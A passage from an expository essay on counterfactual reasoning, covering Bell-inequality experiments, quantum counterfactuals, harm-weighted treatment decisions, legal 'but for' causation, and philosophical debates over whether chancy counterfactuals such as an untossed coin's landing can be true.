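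Researchers can't sample Anna's probability of necessity because it depends jointly on her outcomes with and without the drug, and she can go through the illness only once. The same is true of any quantity that requires the same mechanism to run twice for the same person with different inputs.

The limit is on repeating a mechanism, so an experiment can still compare two suppositions when each involves a different mechanism. Suppose a researcher sends one applicant's CV to two employers, with a man's name on one copy and a woman's on the other. Each employer reads only one copy, so the researcher can jointly sample the first employer's response to one name and the second employer's response to the other. The researcher can't observe how the same employer would have responded to both names, because an employer who has already seen the CV is no longer in the same position.

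The restriction also applies to the steps between a treatment and its outcome. In the example where Anna's drug works by breaking the fever, researchers can't sample a patient's recovery with the drug jointly with the same patient's fever without it. Recovery with the drug depends on the fever with the drug, so the patient's fever would have to run its course twice, once with the drug and once without it.

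Yang and Bareinboim use such distinctions to rank causal graphs by how much they assume. Suppose that in one graph the name on the CV affects both employers and nothing else connects their decisions. On the strongest reading of this graph, the first employer's pair of responses, one to each name, is independent of the second employer's pair. Sending out CVs with different names can refute part of this claim, but no experiment can check all of it. Assumptions that let researchers answer more questions are generally harder to refute.

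### Results of measurements nobody made

Every possible pair of recovery rates in Anna's trial fits some mixture of response types, so no result could have shown that patients lack fixed outcomes. An experiment in quantum physics can test whether outcomes are fixed, and its results conflict with fixed outcomes.

A source sends one particle of a pair to Tara and the other to Vlad, who are far apart. Each of them chooses at random between two measurements, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. Let A₀ and A₁ be the results that Tara's two measurements would give, and B₀ and B₁ the results that Vlad's would give. They make only one measurement each, so two of the four numbers go unobserved. Suppose that all four exist anyway, and consider

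A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

If B₀ and B₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average over many pairs lies between −2 and 2.

Multiplying out gives A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁. Tara and Vlad can measure only one of these four products on each pair of particles. But because they choose their measurements at random, they can estimate the average of each product from the pairs on which they measured it, just as a trial uses the half of patients who took the drug to estimate the recovery rate if all of them had taken it.

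For suitable measurements on entangled particles, quantum mechanics predicts an average of about 0.71 for each of the first three products and −0.71 for the last, which gives a total of 2√2, or about 2.83. Physicists have repeatedly measured totals above 2, including in 2015 experiments where light had no time to travel between the two stations during a measurement.

Each particle, like each person in the PeptAid example, has four possible response types, so a pair has 16. Many mixtures of types fit Anna's trial, but no mixture of the 16 types fits these results.

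### Which assumption fails

The physicist John Bell proved the original version of this result in 1964. Besides the existence of the four numbers, the argument assumes that Tara's result doesn't depend on which measurement Vlad chooses, since otherwise A₀ could have two different values. It also assumes that their choices are unrelated to the values the particles carry.

*Counterfactual quantum measurements* quotes the statistician Richard Gill, who would give up the idea that unperformed measurements have definite results. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, keeps that idea but allows Tara's result to depend on Vlad's choice. Every combination of measurements then has a definite result, and counterfactuals about them have definite answers. Someone could also claim that the choices are related to the particles, but this is like saying that the coin in Anna's trial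 was somehow biased towards certain patients. Without some explanation of how that could happen, accepting it would undermine randomised trials in general.

Suresh, Frembs and Cavalcanti (2023) emphasise in *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* that giving up definite results doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose that the particles carry only probabilities from their shared source, and that chance at each station then determines the result. Let a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁ be the average results that those probabilities imply, each between −1 and 1. Then a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁) is at most |b₀ + b₁| + |b₀ − b₁|, which is twice the larger of |b₀| and |b₁|, and so at most 2.

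The experiments therefore also rule out chancy models in which the shared source explains all the correlation between the stations. The ordinary picture of causes has to change, whether or not it includes chance. So the experiments are not a good reason to dismiss counterfactuals about patients. Suresh and colleagues doubt that a lawyer could get a malpractice suit thrown out by citing the physicist Asher Peres's remark that "unperformed experiments have no results".

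### Counterfactuals in quantum theory

Suresh and colleagues adapted Pearl's three steps to quantum systems. Abduction updates the probabilities of any classical background variables, action changes the measurements, and prediction uses quantum theory to calculate the probabilities of the new results. The answer is usually a probability, because even complete knowledge of the background variables may not determine a result. They proved that their method gives the same answers as Pearl's for questions that an ordinary structural causal model can express. Unlike Pearl's models, their method also allows one event to depend counterfactually on another when neither causes the other.

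Ingita Banerjee, Kiarn Laverick and Howard Wiseman take a different route in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*. They hold fixed every classical event that isn't downstream of the changed measurement, including events that the person asking doesn't know about. The probability of a counterfactual result c, if the measurement had been a′, is then

Σ_f P(c | a′, f) P(f | evidence),

where f runs over the possible values of the fixed events.

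For example, Tara measures her particle's spin vertically and gets "up". Vlad measures his at 45 degrees from vertical, and Tara doesn't know his result. What is the chance that she would have got "right" if she had measured horizontally? We label Vlad's results so that they always match Tara's when the two measure in the same direction. When their directions are 45 degrees apart, the results match about 85% of the time.

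Tara's "up" therefore means there is an 85% chance that Vlad got "up and right". His diagonal is also 45 degrees from horizontal, so if he did, she would have had an 85% chance of "right". If he got the opposite result, she would have had a 15% chance. Her total chance of "right" would have been 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, which is three quarters with unrounded figures.

Simply predicting the result of a horizontal measurement would give a probability of one half, and so would imagining that Tara had measured vertically first and then horizontally. The counterfactual probability is higher because Tara's actual result is evidence about Vlad's result, which is held fixed. If Vlad hadn't measured anything, there would have been no result to hold fixed, and the probability would have been one half.

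Physicists can test the 85%, but they can't test the three quarters directly, because no particle can undergo both Tara's actual measurement and her imagined one as its first. The researchers call the three quarters a "supposability" to distinguish it from a probability that can be observed directly. Someone who chose to let the outcome at Vlad's station be drawn again at random would get one half from the same physics.

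The same paper extends the rule to cases where the observers communicate. In one example, Tara and Vlad monitor the light from an atom, and near the end Tara sends Vlad a signal that determines how he measures. Her choice can then affect his last few results, so the rule no longer holds them fixed. Banerjee and colleagues represent such cases with graphs in which some arrows carry quantum systems and others carry ordinary information, and the graph determines what to hold fixed.

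### Giving one mechanism two inputs at once

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reported in December 2025 that quantum physics can also help with ordinary counterfactuals. They consider a mechanism that turns a yes-or-no input into a yes-or-no output by following one of the four possible rules, chosen at random in fixed proportions on each use. If we can only input yes or no, the results don't determine those proportions, which was also the problem in Anna's trial.

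Now suppose the mechanism is a quantum device that can accept a superposition, a state that combines 0 and 1. Its output is then linked to both possible inputs at once. A joint measurement on the input and output can test for a particular entangled state in which the two agree. The test always succeeds if the output copies the input, never succeeds if the output reverses it, and succeeds a quarter of the time if the output ignores it.

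If the proportions are the same as in Anna's trial, the output copies the input with probability 0.6 − a and ignores it with probability 2a, since a is the share who recover either way and also the share who recover neither way. The test therefore succeeds with probability

(0.6 − a) + 2a/4 = 0.6 − a/2.

This is 40% if a is 0.4, 48% if a is 0.24, and 60% if a is 0. By repeating the test many times, we could therefore learn which of the three models from Anna's trial was right, and so determine the probability of necessity. For a device of this kind, the difference between the models is not metaphysical even by Dawid's standard.

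This doesn't help Anna, because the device must process the superposition without registering whether the input was 0 or 1, whereas a body registers whether it has received a drug. If the device did register the input, the test would succeed 30% of the time regardless of a. The method also assumes that a definite rule applies each time, so it measures how two outcomes pair up only if both outcomes exist.

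Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that for quantum devices whose input and output have more than two possible values, the method still determines how the outcomes under any two inputs go together. It doesn't always do so for three or more inputs, although it can narrow the range of possibilities more than ordinary experiments can. They considered only tests that use the device once at a time, and left open whether using many copies together would reveal more. They also found that the advantage for yes-or-no variables exists in a simplified theory that has a classical explanation, so it may not depend on the strangest features of quantum mechanics.

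## Decisions that depend on what would have happened

Dawid's decision analysis lets a doctor who cares only about recovery choose a treatment without knowing the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) turn this into a general rule that each patient should get the treatment more likely to lead to recovery, given what the doctor knows about that patient. No other rule using the same information leads to more recoveries.

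The pairing matters to a doctor who thinks it is worse to kill a patient with a drug than to let one die by withholding it. People often connect this view with the maxim "first, do no harm". Suppose a doctor adds one point for each patient the drug helps and subtracts two for each patient it harms. For 1,000 patients, the three models from Anna's trial give:

| | a = 0.4 | a = 0.24 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
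| Helped | 200 | 360 | 600 |
| Harmed | 0 | 160 | 400 |
| Helped minus harmed | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Helped minus twice harmed | 200 | 40 | −200 |

If harm and benefit have equal weight, the doctor can ignore *a*, the share of patients who recover either way. If harm has double weight, the doctor should prescribe the drug under the first two models and withhold it under the third.

### When the pairing drops out

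Let h, d, e and n be the value of treating a patient whom the drug helps, a patient whom it harms, one who recovers either way and one who recovers neither way. The average value of treatment is then

(0.6 − a)h + (0.4 − a)d + ae + an = 0.6h + 0.4d + a(e + n − h − d).

The unknown *a* drops out exactly when h + d = e + n. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) report in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that some researchers call this condition "gain equality". It holds if helping is worth 1, harming is worth −1 and the other two are worth 0. It still holds if the drug has the same cost for everybody, because all four values fall by the same amount. It fails if harming is worth −2 instead.

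According to *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026), trial data are guaranteed to determine the average value of a policy only if the value of each decision is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. With two options, scoring decisions this way always leads to the same choices as some score that ignores counterfactuals, but with three or more it may not.

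### Two guns

*Russian roulette*, by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, gives harm double weight in a case where the right choice is obvious. Someone forced to play can keep a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or switch to one that kills with probability 1/7, and should switch.

Suppose that each player's outcome with each gun is already fixed, and that the two outcomes are independent. Of 42 players, 30 would survive with either gun and 1 would die with either. The switch would save 6 and kill 5. If a life saved counts for half as much as a life lost, the average value of switching is

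(0.5 × 6 − 5) / 42 = −1/21,

so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Under this scoring, the second gun's risk would have to be below 1/11 before switching was worthwhile.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to treat the spin of the cylinder as random and score each gun by the player's probability of surviving it. Switching guns raises that probability from 5/6 to 6/7, a gain of 1/42. Gains count half, so switching has a value of +1/84. There is no loss to penalise, because switching lowers every player's risk.

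Both calculations are consistent with the same joint distribution of 30, 6, 5 and 1 players in 42, but we apply the penalty at different points. In the first, we compare the two outcomes for each player, apply the penalty to the losses, and then average. In the second, we average over the spins and then compare. If gains and losses had equal weight, the order wouldn't matter, and both calculations would give 1/42.

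Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, independent condition. Nobody knows which patients have which condition, and each patient can receive only one antidote. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but now the 5 in 42 are particular people whom the current antidote would save and the new one would let die. Someone who gives extra weight to harming such people has a reason to keep the current antidote, and the −1/21 reflects that reason. A patient who only wants to survive should still prefer the new one.

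Fixed outcomes alone don't justify the penalty, however. In Gelman and Mikhaeil's last variation, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. The numbers determine who leaves, but nothing else distinguishes those customers from the ones who would stay. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random. Whether to apply the penalty then depends on why the decision-maker cares about harm, as well as on whether the outcomes are fixed.

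Chance alone does not remove the penalty either. Beckers's procedure treats the two outcomes as independent, so the switch of guns still counts as killing 5 players in 42. Watson and Beckers (2026, *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*) acknowledge that this probability of harm is almost always above zero, even for a treatment that raises everyone's chance of recovery. If half of patients recover by pure chance, with or without a useless drug, the procedure counts the drug as harming a quarter of them. Watson and Beckers suggest considering how much harm an ineffective treatment would appear to cause when deciding how much weight to give harm. That seems necessary, since few people who want to avoid harming patients worry about such coincidences.

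### Is it irrational to penalise harm?

Gelman and Mikhaeil also argue that scores like these violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. Koch and colleagues reply that this is true only if we describe each option solely by its own outcomes. If we also include what would have happened under the other options, the preferences satisfy all the axioms.

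The same numbers can describe a judge's choice between releasing someone before trial and imposing cash bail. Without bail, 83% of people would not be rearrested; with bail, 86% would not. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably release people despite the higher rearrest rate, believing that harm done by the state is worse than harm it fails to prevent. Like the snakebite example, though, this one is persuasive only if bail would push particular people into crime. If rearrest were as random as the spin of a cylinder, the 12% would be a product of the independence assumption.

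Koch and colleagues also object to the remedy. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the value of switching guns can be written in several equivalent ways, and these stop being equivalent when we insert probabilities. One is "half the difference if it is a gain, the full difference if it is a loss", which gives +1/84. Another is

0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁),

where y₀ and y₁ are the outcomes with the old and new gun. Inserting 5/6 and 6/7 gives −1/21 again. Someone who has only a list of the values for each response type therefore has to choose a formula before applying the remedy.

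Gelman and Mikhaeil add that scoring options by their probabilities removes the asymmetry, because a decision-maker with two options then chooses the one with the higher probability of a good outcome. This is true when everyone has the same probabilities, but not when a single treatment has to serve people with different ones. If a new drug raised the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for half of patients and lowered it by 15 for the rest, and doctors couldn't tell them apart, the average gain would be 2.5 points. But if gains counted half as much as losses, the drug's value would be 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 points. Gelman and Mikhaeil want the extra weight on losses to apply to differences like these and not to luck within a patient, which is the most defensible version of "do no harm" in this debate. Applying it requires knowing how much of the variation is luck, and a single trial can't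 show that.

### The dispute over personalised treatment

The same disagreement has divided researchers who study how to choose treatments for individual patients. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that doctors should consider the probability that a drug helps a patient and the probability that it harms them, as well as the difference between these probabilities. They compare a useless drug with one that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. Trials of the two drugs would have identical results, with 10% of patients dying in every group. But if both drugs also relieved pain, Mueller and Pearl think patients in mild pain would be happy to take the first and afraid to take the second.

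A critic can reply that the fear is misplaced because a patient's risk of death is 10% with either drug or with neither. The difference between the drugs matters more to researchers. If they could identify which patients the second drug saves and which it kills, they could prevent all the deaths by giving it only to those it saves. They could not do this with the useless drug, because it saves no one.

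Mueller and Pearl's main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with it and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. Records show that 70% of each sex choose the drug. Subtraction, as in the lawsuit about Mr. A, shows that the drug harms no women and helps 28% of them. For 100 men, the results are very different:

| Men who survive | 70 who choose the drug | 30 who avoid it | All 100 |
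|---|---|---|---|
| If all take it | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| If none do | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| If each man chooses | 49 | 21 | 70 |

The drug saves 49 of every 100 men and kills 21. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should not hesitate to take it, while men have a serious risk to consider. They add that a marker identifying the men the drug would kill could raise men's survival to 70%.

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". If a doctor gives harm three times the weight of benefit, the drug fails the test for men, because 49 is less than 3 × 21. Withholding it from all men would mean that 21% survive instead of 49%, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. They also share Dawid's earlier doubts about fixed outcomes, and question whether trials and records ever describe the same kind of patient. In TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs, two groups of centres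 followed nearly identical protocols, yet patients taking the same drug had different outcomes in each group.

Their objection about survival is strong, but they overlook the last row of the table, as do Mueller and Pearl in their warning to men. Among men who want the drug, 70% survive with it and none without it, and among the others the figures are reversed. The best policy for these men is therefore to ask each of them whether he wants the drug and follow his answer. As Dawid and Senn themselves note, a patient's preference is a characteristic like any other, and a doctor who knows it can use it without considering counterfactuals.

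Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish two definitions of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with the treatment they received than they would have done with the alternative. Interventionist harm occurs when a doctor gives a treatment with worse expected results than the alternative for patients with the same known characteristics. The interventionist definition fits medical practice better in one respect. Doctors may prescribe either of two drugs that do equally well in trials, and nobody accuses them of breaking their oath because some patients would have done better on the other. The interventionist definition also lets a health authority check its policy against recorded outcomes. Sarvet and Stensrud warn that a policy that aims to avoid counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths, and that patients will almost never learn whether it spared them such harm.

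Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) later proved, in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, that the two definitions agree about when trials and records together reveal harm. The data show that a treatment harms somebody, in the counterfactual sense, exactly when they show that it does worse on average either among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it. For Mueller and Pearl's men, the treatment does worse among those who would avoid it.

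This settles less than it seems to, because a cautious doctor may also worry about harm that the data allow but don't reveal. Mueller and Pearl's proposal amounts to treating a patient only if

P(helped) > (1 + λ) P(harmed),

where λ is the extra weight on harm. With λ = 0, this is Dawid and Senn's rule, so *Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes the proposal as a generalisation of the standard one. The share helped minus the share harmed always equals the average effect, so the condition is the same as P(harmed) < (average effect)/λ.

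Watson and Beckers note that a doctor can therefore often apply the rule without knowing the exact probability of harm. Dawid and Senn gave an example with the same 49% and 21%, in which other records put the share harmed between 0 and 12%, and treated the remaining uncertainty as a defect of the approach. But even if the drug harms 12%, it helps 40%, more than three times as many. With a third set of records, the drug could harm as many as 16%, in which case it would help 44%, less than three times as many, so the rule gives no answer. If we also assume that the drug doesn't lower any patient's chance of recovery, it could harm at most 11.5%, and the doctor should prescribe it. This assumption is weaker than monotonicity, which rules out harm altogether, and more plausible if recovery involves luck.

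### Going round in a circle

Another objection arises when there are more than two treatments. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for tuberculosis and rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

- **No treatment:** 1/6 of patients get result 1, and 5/6 get result 4.
- **Strong antibiotics:** half get result 2, and half get result 5.
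- **Weak antibiotics:** 5/6 get result 3, and 1/6 get result 6.

However patients' results under one treatment pair up with their results under another, at least half do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment is at least as likely to help as to harm could therefore go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing. Giving each result a score and comparing the treatments' average scores avoids this cycle.

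Koch and colleagues answer that the circular ranking comes from comparing the options two at a time. A doctor who scores each option against all the others at once gets a consistent ranking. But whether the doctor prefers strong antibiotics to nothing may then depend on whether weak antibiotics exist, even if nobody will prescribe them.

### What a court would do with Anna's range

Under the "more probable than not" standard, a court has to decide whether the probability of necessity is above one half, so it can't choose to consider only outcomes, as a doctor can.

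Suppose Anna's figures describe a factory instead of a drug, so that 60% of workers exposed to its fumes fall ill, compared with 40% of similar workers who were not exposed. Anna was exposed and fell ill. Her probability of necessity is between one third and 1, as before. Neither she nor the company can show from these figures whether it is above or below one half, so Anna loses if the burden of proof is on her.

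Suppose 600 of 1,000 workers exposed to fumes fall ill, and the fumes made the difference for at least 200 of them. The probability that the fumes made the difference for any one sick worker is then between one third and one. A court that required proof from these figures alone would reject all 600 claims, while a court that used the midpoint of the range, two thirds, would accept all 600, although as many as 400 of those workers might have fallen ill anyway. Evidence that distinguishes between the workers, such as a blood marker, could reduce both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances.

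An expert witness could offer a single number by assuming that Anna's outcomes with and without the fumes are independent. Her probability of necessity would then be 60%, and she would win. A judge should be suspicious of this argument, because under independence the probability of necessity is the share of unexposed people who stay well, whatever effect the exposure has. If other fumes raised the risk of an illness from 10% to 10.1%, the probability of necessity would be 90% for every exposed worker who fell ill, and the factory would have to compensate them all. The lower bound in that case is about 1%. Beckers's defence of independence requires a complete model, which a court will rarely have.

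Medical malpractice cases in the United States can involve a stricter test. On one interpretation that Sarvet and Stensrud discuss, a doctor is liable only if it was possible to determine, at the time of treatment, that the bad outcome would not occur "but for" the doctor's actions. They read this as requiring certainty that patients like the one treated always do badly with the treatment and never without it. Although the test is worded as a counterfactual, outcome rates alone can show whether it is met, so it needs no assumption about pairing.

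Mr. A's family would fail this test. Although the data implied that the drug killed him, only 2 in 1,000 of the patients who chose it died, so nobody could have known beforehand that he would be one of them.

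## Whether chancy counterfactuals have a truth value

A court may have to rule on whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, even if recovery involved real chance and nothing determined what would have happened. Such a ruling can be correct only if counterfactuals about chance processes can be true. Philosophers usually discuss this using a fair coin that nobody ever tosses, and ask whether it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it. They assume that the toss would have been truly random, so no earlier fact would have settled the result.

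In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek quotes two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they can look. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In the second story, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Here we are much less tempted to say that one of them must be right.

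### One selected world or several tied ones

Stalnaker and Lewis both evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the worlds most like ours in which the supposition is true. Cariani (2019), in *Conditionals in selection semantics*, gives Stalnaker's rule, on which "if A, B" is true when B is true in the closest world where A is true. A coin lands only one way in a single world, so either it would have landed heads if flipped or it would not have. This is an instance of conditional excluded middle, the principle that either B would have happened if A had, or B would not have happened if A had.

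No imagined toss is closer to reality than another, so Stalnaker allows many equally good ways of selecting the world in which the coin is tossed. A claim is true if it is true on every selection, false if it is false on every selection, and otherwise indeterminate. "It would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are therefore both indeterminate, but "it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true because one of the two holds on every selection.

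Lewis allows worlds to tie for closest. The standard example supposes that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. As *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* explains, there seems to be no good reason to count worlds where both are French as closer than worlds where both are Italian, or the reverse. For Lewis, a "would" claim is true only if it holds in all the closest worlds, and a "might" claim is true if it holds in at least one. Worlds where the coin lands heads likewise tie with worlds where it lands tails, so "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, but it might have landed either way.

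Ordinary speech gives some support to Stalnaker. *Talking about worlds* reports that Lewis conceded that denying both claims about Bizet and Verdi sounds contradictory. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, examine the related evidence that "it's not the case that it would have landed heads" seems to mean the same as "it would not have landed heads". On Lewis's theory, the first is true of our coin and the second is false. Timothy Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis in distinguishing the two, which lets him say that every such claim is either true or false.

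*Talking about worlds* shows why we can't simply combine the attractive parts of Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories. Suppose the coin might have landed heads. By Lewis's definition of "might", it is false that it would not have landed heads. By conditional excluded middle, it would therefore have landed heads. "Might" would then imply "would", which is absurd. A defender of Stalnaker has to give "might" another meaning, for example that we can't rule out that the coin would have landed heads.

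Conditional excluded middle always holds in a deterministic causal model, as it does in Stalnaker's theory, because the equations return one value for each intervention once we fix the background values u. If Anna's severity is 5, it is true that she would not have recovered without the drug. Her severity is a fact about her that determines this answer, whereas no fact about an untossed coin determines that it would have landed heads. We can model the coin with one u for heads and another for tails, but then we have to add that no fact determines which u is correct.

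The models of Barbero and Beckers, whose equations can return several values, give the same results for the coin as Lewis's theory. But the ties depend on how similar whole worlds are in Lewis's theory, and only on what the equation for the coin allows in a causal model.

Hájek gives an example where this difference matters. Suppose someone has wired the untossed coin to a doomsday machine that destroys the world if the coin lands tails and does nothing if it lands heads. A world where the coin lands heads is much more like ours, so a theory based on similarity seems to imply that the coin would have landed heads. That can't be right if the coin is fair. In a causal model, the machine comes after the coin and doesn't influence it, so both results remain possible.

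### The argument that most counterfactuals are false

Lewis's verdict on the coin may seem harmless, but it is hard to confine to coins. The philosopher John Hawthorne made the point with a dropped plate, and Hájek has developed the argument at length. It runs as follows:

1. According to quantum mechanics, if you had dropped the plate, there would have been a tiny chance of its flying off sideways.
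2. So if you had dropped it, it might have flown off sideways.
3. If it might have flown off sideways, then it is false that it would have fallen to the floor.
4. So it is false that it would have fallen to the floor.
5. Nearly all ordinary counterfactuals involve some such chance, so nearly all of them are false.

In support of the third step, Hájek asks us to say aloud that a coin might land tails if tossed and would land heads if tossed. The second claim rules out the tails outcome that the first allows. He also argues that the "would" claim is false rather than indeterminate, because it is definitely true that the coin might land tails, and anything incompatible with a definite truth is definitely false.

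Hájek argues against the view that a high enough chance makes a "would" claim true. Suppose a coin has a one in a million chance of landing tails, and we treat that chance as small enough to ignore. If the coin were tossed 100 million times, the first toss would land heads, the second would land heads, and so on for every toss. Together these claims imply that all the tosses would land heads. But we should expect about 100 tails, and the chance of getting none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same rule the tosses would not all land heads. This is a contradiction, and a stricter threshold only means that more tosses are needed to produce it.

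The contradiction also depends on the principle that if B would have happened and C would have happened, then both would have. Stalnaker and Lewis both accept this principle, and it is hard to see how it could fail, so giving up the threshold seems better than rejecting the principle.

Determinism doesn't completely remove the problem. Hájek considers the claim that if he were in his office, he would be breathing normally. Even if the air obeys deterministic laws, some rare arrangement of its molecules would send all the air into one corner, and "if I were in my office" doesn't specify the arrangement. A deterministic causal model avoids this by keeping the background values as they actually are. But it still has to specify how the plate leaves your hand, and "if you had dropped it" covers many ways of letting go. Zeus's transplant raised the same problem when nobody had named the surgeon.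 A more precise supposition solves it, but not if the falling itself is chancy.

Hájek thinks that counterfactuals are false but still worth asserting, and that many have true substitutes, such as "it would very probably have fallen".

Boylan argues in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that if a tiny chance of a different outcome makes a "would" counterfactual false, we also lose most of our knowledge of the future. Suppose you see a plate slip from a friend's hand but can't tell which hand. You know that it will smash, so you know that either it didn't slip from the left hand or it will smash. Since you haven't ruled out the left hand, this seems to entitle you to conclude that if it slipped from the left hand, it will smash. But there is a tiny chance that it won't. If that chance makes "it would have smashed" false, it should also make this "if" sentence false, and nobody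 can know something false. It would follow that you never knew the plate would smash. The same reasoning applies to most of our other knowledge of the future.

Sceptics could treat indicatives and counterfactuals differently by saying that the indicative "if the plate slipped from the left hand, it will smash" is usually true, but that we no longer count as knowing it once someone mentions strange possibilities. Boylan thinks something like this is right, but of counterfactuals too. The argument makes it difficult to be sceptical only about counterfactuals, but it will not worry someone who already thinks we can only be nearly certain about falling plates.

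### Four attempts to rescue the plate

Lewis replied that a dropped plate flying sideways would be a "quasi-miracle". It would break no law, but it would be such a remarkable coincidence that worlds containing it are less like ours. On his view, the plate falls in all the closest worlds where it is dropped, so it would have fallen, and it is false that it might not have.

Hájek objects that what counts as remarkable depends on what people find surprising, while the laws of physics only assign such events a chance. The reply also excludes too much. If 100 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle, then no series of 100 tosses would produce it, however often we repeated the experiment. But in 10³² repetitions we should expect it about 79 times, and its absence would be remarkable too.

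The philosopher Robert Williams tried to improve on Lewis's account by replacing "remarkable" with "atypical". All heads is as probable as any other particular sequence, but it is atypical because most sequences are well mixed. Hájek objects that this makes it true by definition that a coin tossed many times would behave typically, when it might not. *Quasi-miracles, typicality, and counterfactuals* (2011) also rejects both accounts, using the example of a fair coin tossed a million times. Lewis and Williams have to deny that the coin might have landed heads every time. The paper argues that we should instead deny that it definitely wouldn't have, or hold that the two claims are compatible.

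Sarah Moss denies that "the plate would have fallen" contradicts "the plate might have flown sideways." On her view, the first claim can be true even though it sounds wrong after someone has mentioned the second. Speakers who can't rule out the sideways flight would be irresponsible to insist that the plate would have fallen, but an irresponsible assertion can still be true. Similarly, "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd, though it could easily be true of someone indoors.

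Boylan points out that when two sentences clash, as in "I know it's raining, but it isn't", we normally conclude that they are inconsistent. Anyone who attributes the clash to the rules of conversation instead therefore needs separate evidence, and Boylan offers the argument about knowledge of the future as such evidence. But explaining why we hesitate to say that the plate would have fallen, when there was a chance it wouldn't have, doesn't tell us what would make it true.

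Stalnaker's theory avoids that question by calling the claim indeterminate, because the plate falls on nearly every way of selecting a world but not on all of them. This is less drastic than calling the claim false, but it still means that almost nothing we say about what would have happened is true. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, complains that "indeterminate" is an unhelpful verdict on so many claims. It doesn't distinguish the plate, which would almost certainly have fallen, from the coin.

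Stefánsson (2017) proposes that there are primitive facts about what would have happened, which nothing more basic explains, and calls them "counterfacts". On this view, one of the Tweedles is right in the second story too, although nobody could ever observe which. The 100 million tosses are also no longer a problem, because there is a counterfact for each toss. Presumably about 100 of the coins would have landed tails, but we don't know which ones.

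Hájek thinks that a counterfact, a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, would have to determine the outcome, so the toss would no longer be random. That doesn't seem to follow. There is a fact about how a coin lands when someone tosses it, and the toss is still random. A counterfact could likewise describe the outcome of an imagined toss without determining it. But unlike the outcome of an actual toss, a counterfact leaves no physical evidence. Beckers excludes variables that represent counterfacts from his models because they don't correspond to anything real.

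Physics also restricts what counterfacts could be like. If there were a counterfact for every measurement that Tara and Vlad might have made on their particles, the experiments show that the counterfacts about each person's measurements couldn't all be independent of what the other person chose to measure, unless the choices were somehow related to the particles. Stefánsson's proposal is consistent with this only if some counterfacts about one place depend on choices made far away.

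### Being half sure

When people are asked how likely it is that the untossed coin would have landed heads, the natural answer is one half. If Lewis is right, the answer should be zero, because someone who knows that the coin is fair knows that it lands tails in some of the closest worlds, and therefore knows that "it would have landed heads" is false.

Edgington makes the same point with other numbers. A doctor tells Fred that he is 90% likely to be cured if he has an operation. Fred declines, and the doctor learns nothing else. The doctor could naturally say afterwards that Fred would very likely have been cured. On Lewis's theory, the doctor should have been 90% confident in the conditional before Fred's decision and then certain that the corresponding counterfactual was false.

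A defender of Lewis can put the 90% inside the counterfactual and say that if Fred had had the operation, he would have had a 90% chance of being cured. Hájek (2014) makes the underlying distinction between the probability of a counterfactual and the probability of its consequent given its antecedent. Edgington replies that the chance need not be the same in every way the operation could have gone. If Fred was equally likely to get a surgeon with a 99% success rate or one with an 81% success rate, the doctor should be 90% confident that he would have been cured, although his chance would not have been 90% with either surgeon. Edgington also replies that it sounds contradictory to say that it's certainly not the case that Fred would have been cured if he had had the operation, but 90% likely that he would have been.

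Followers of Lewis accept both halves of that sentence, reading the 90% as part of the claim, so they have to explain why the two sound wrong together. They can say that we confuse denying that Fred would have been cured with asserting that he would not have been, and that only the assertion conflicts with a 90% chance of a cure. But hardly anyone hears a difference between the denial and the assertion, an observation Todd and colleagues discuss.

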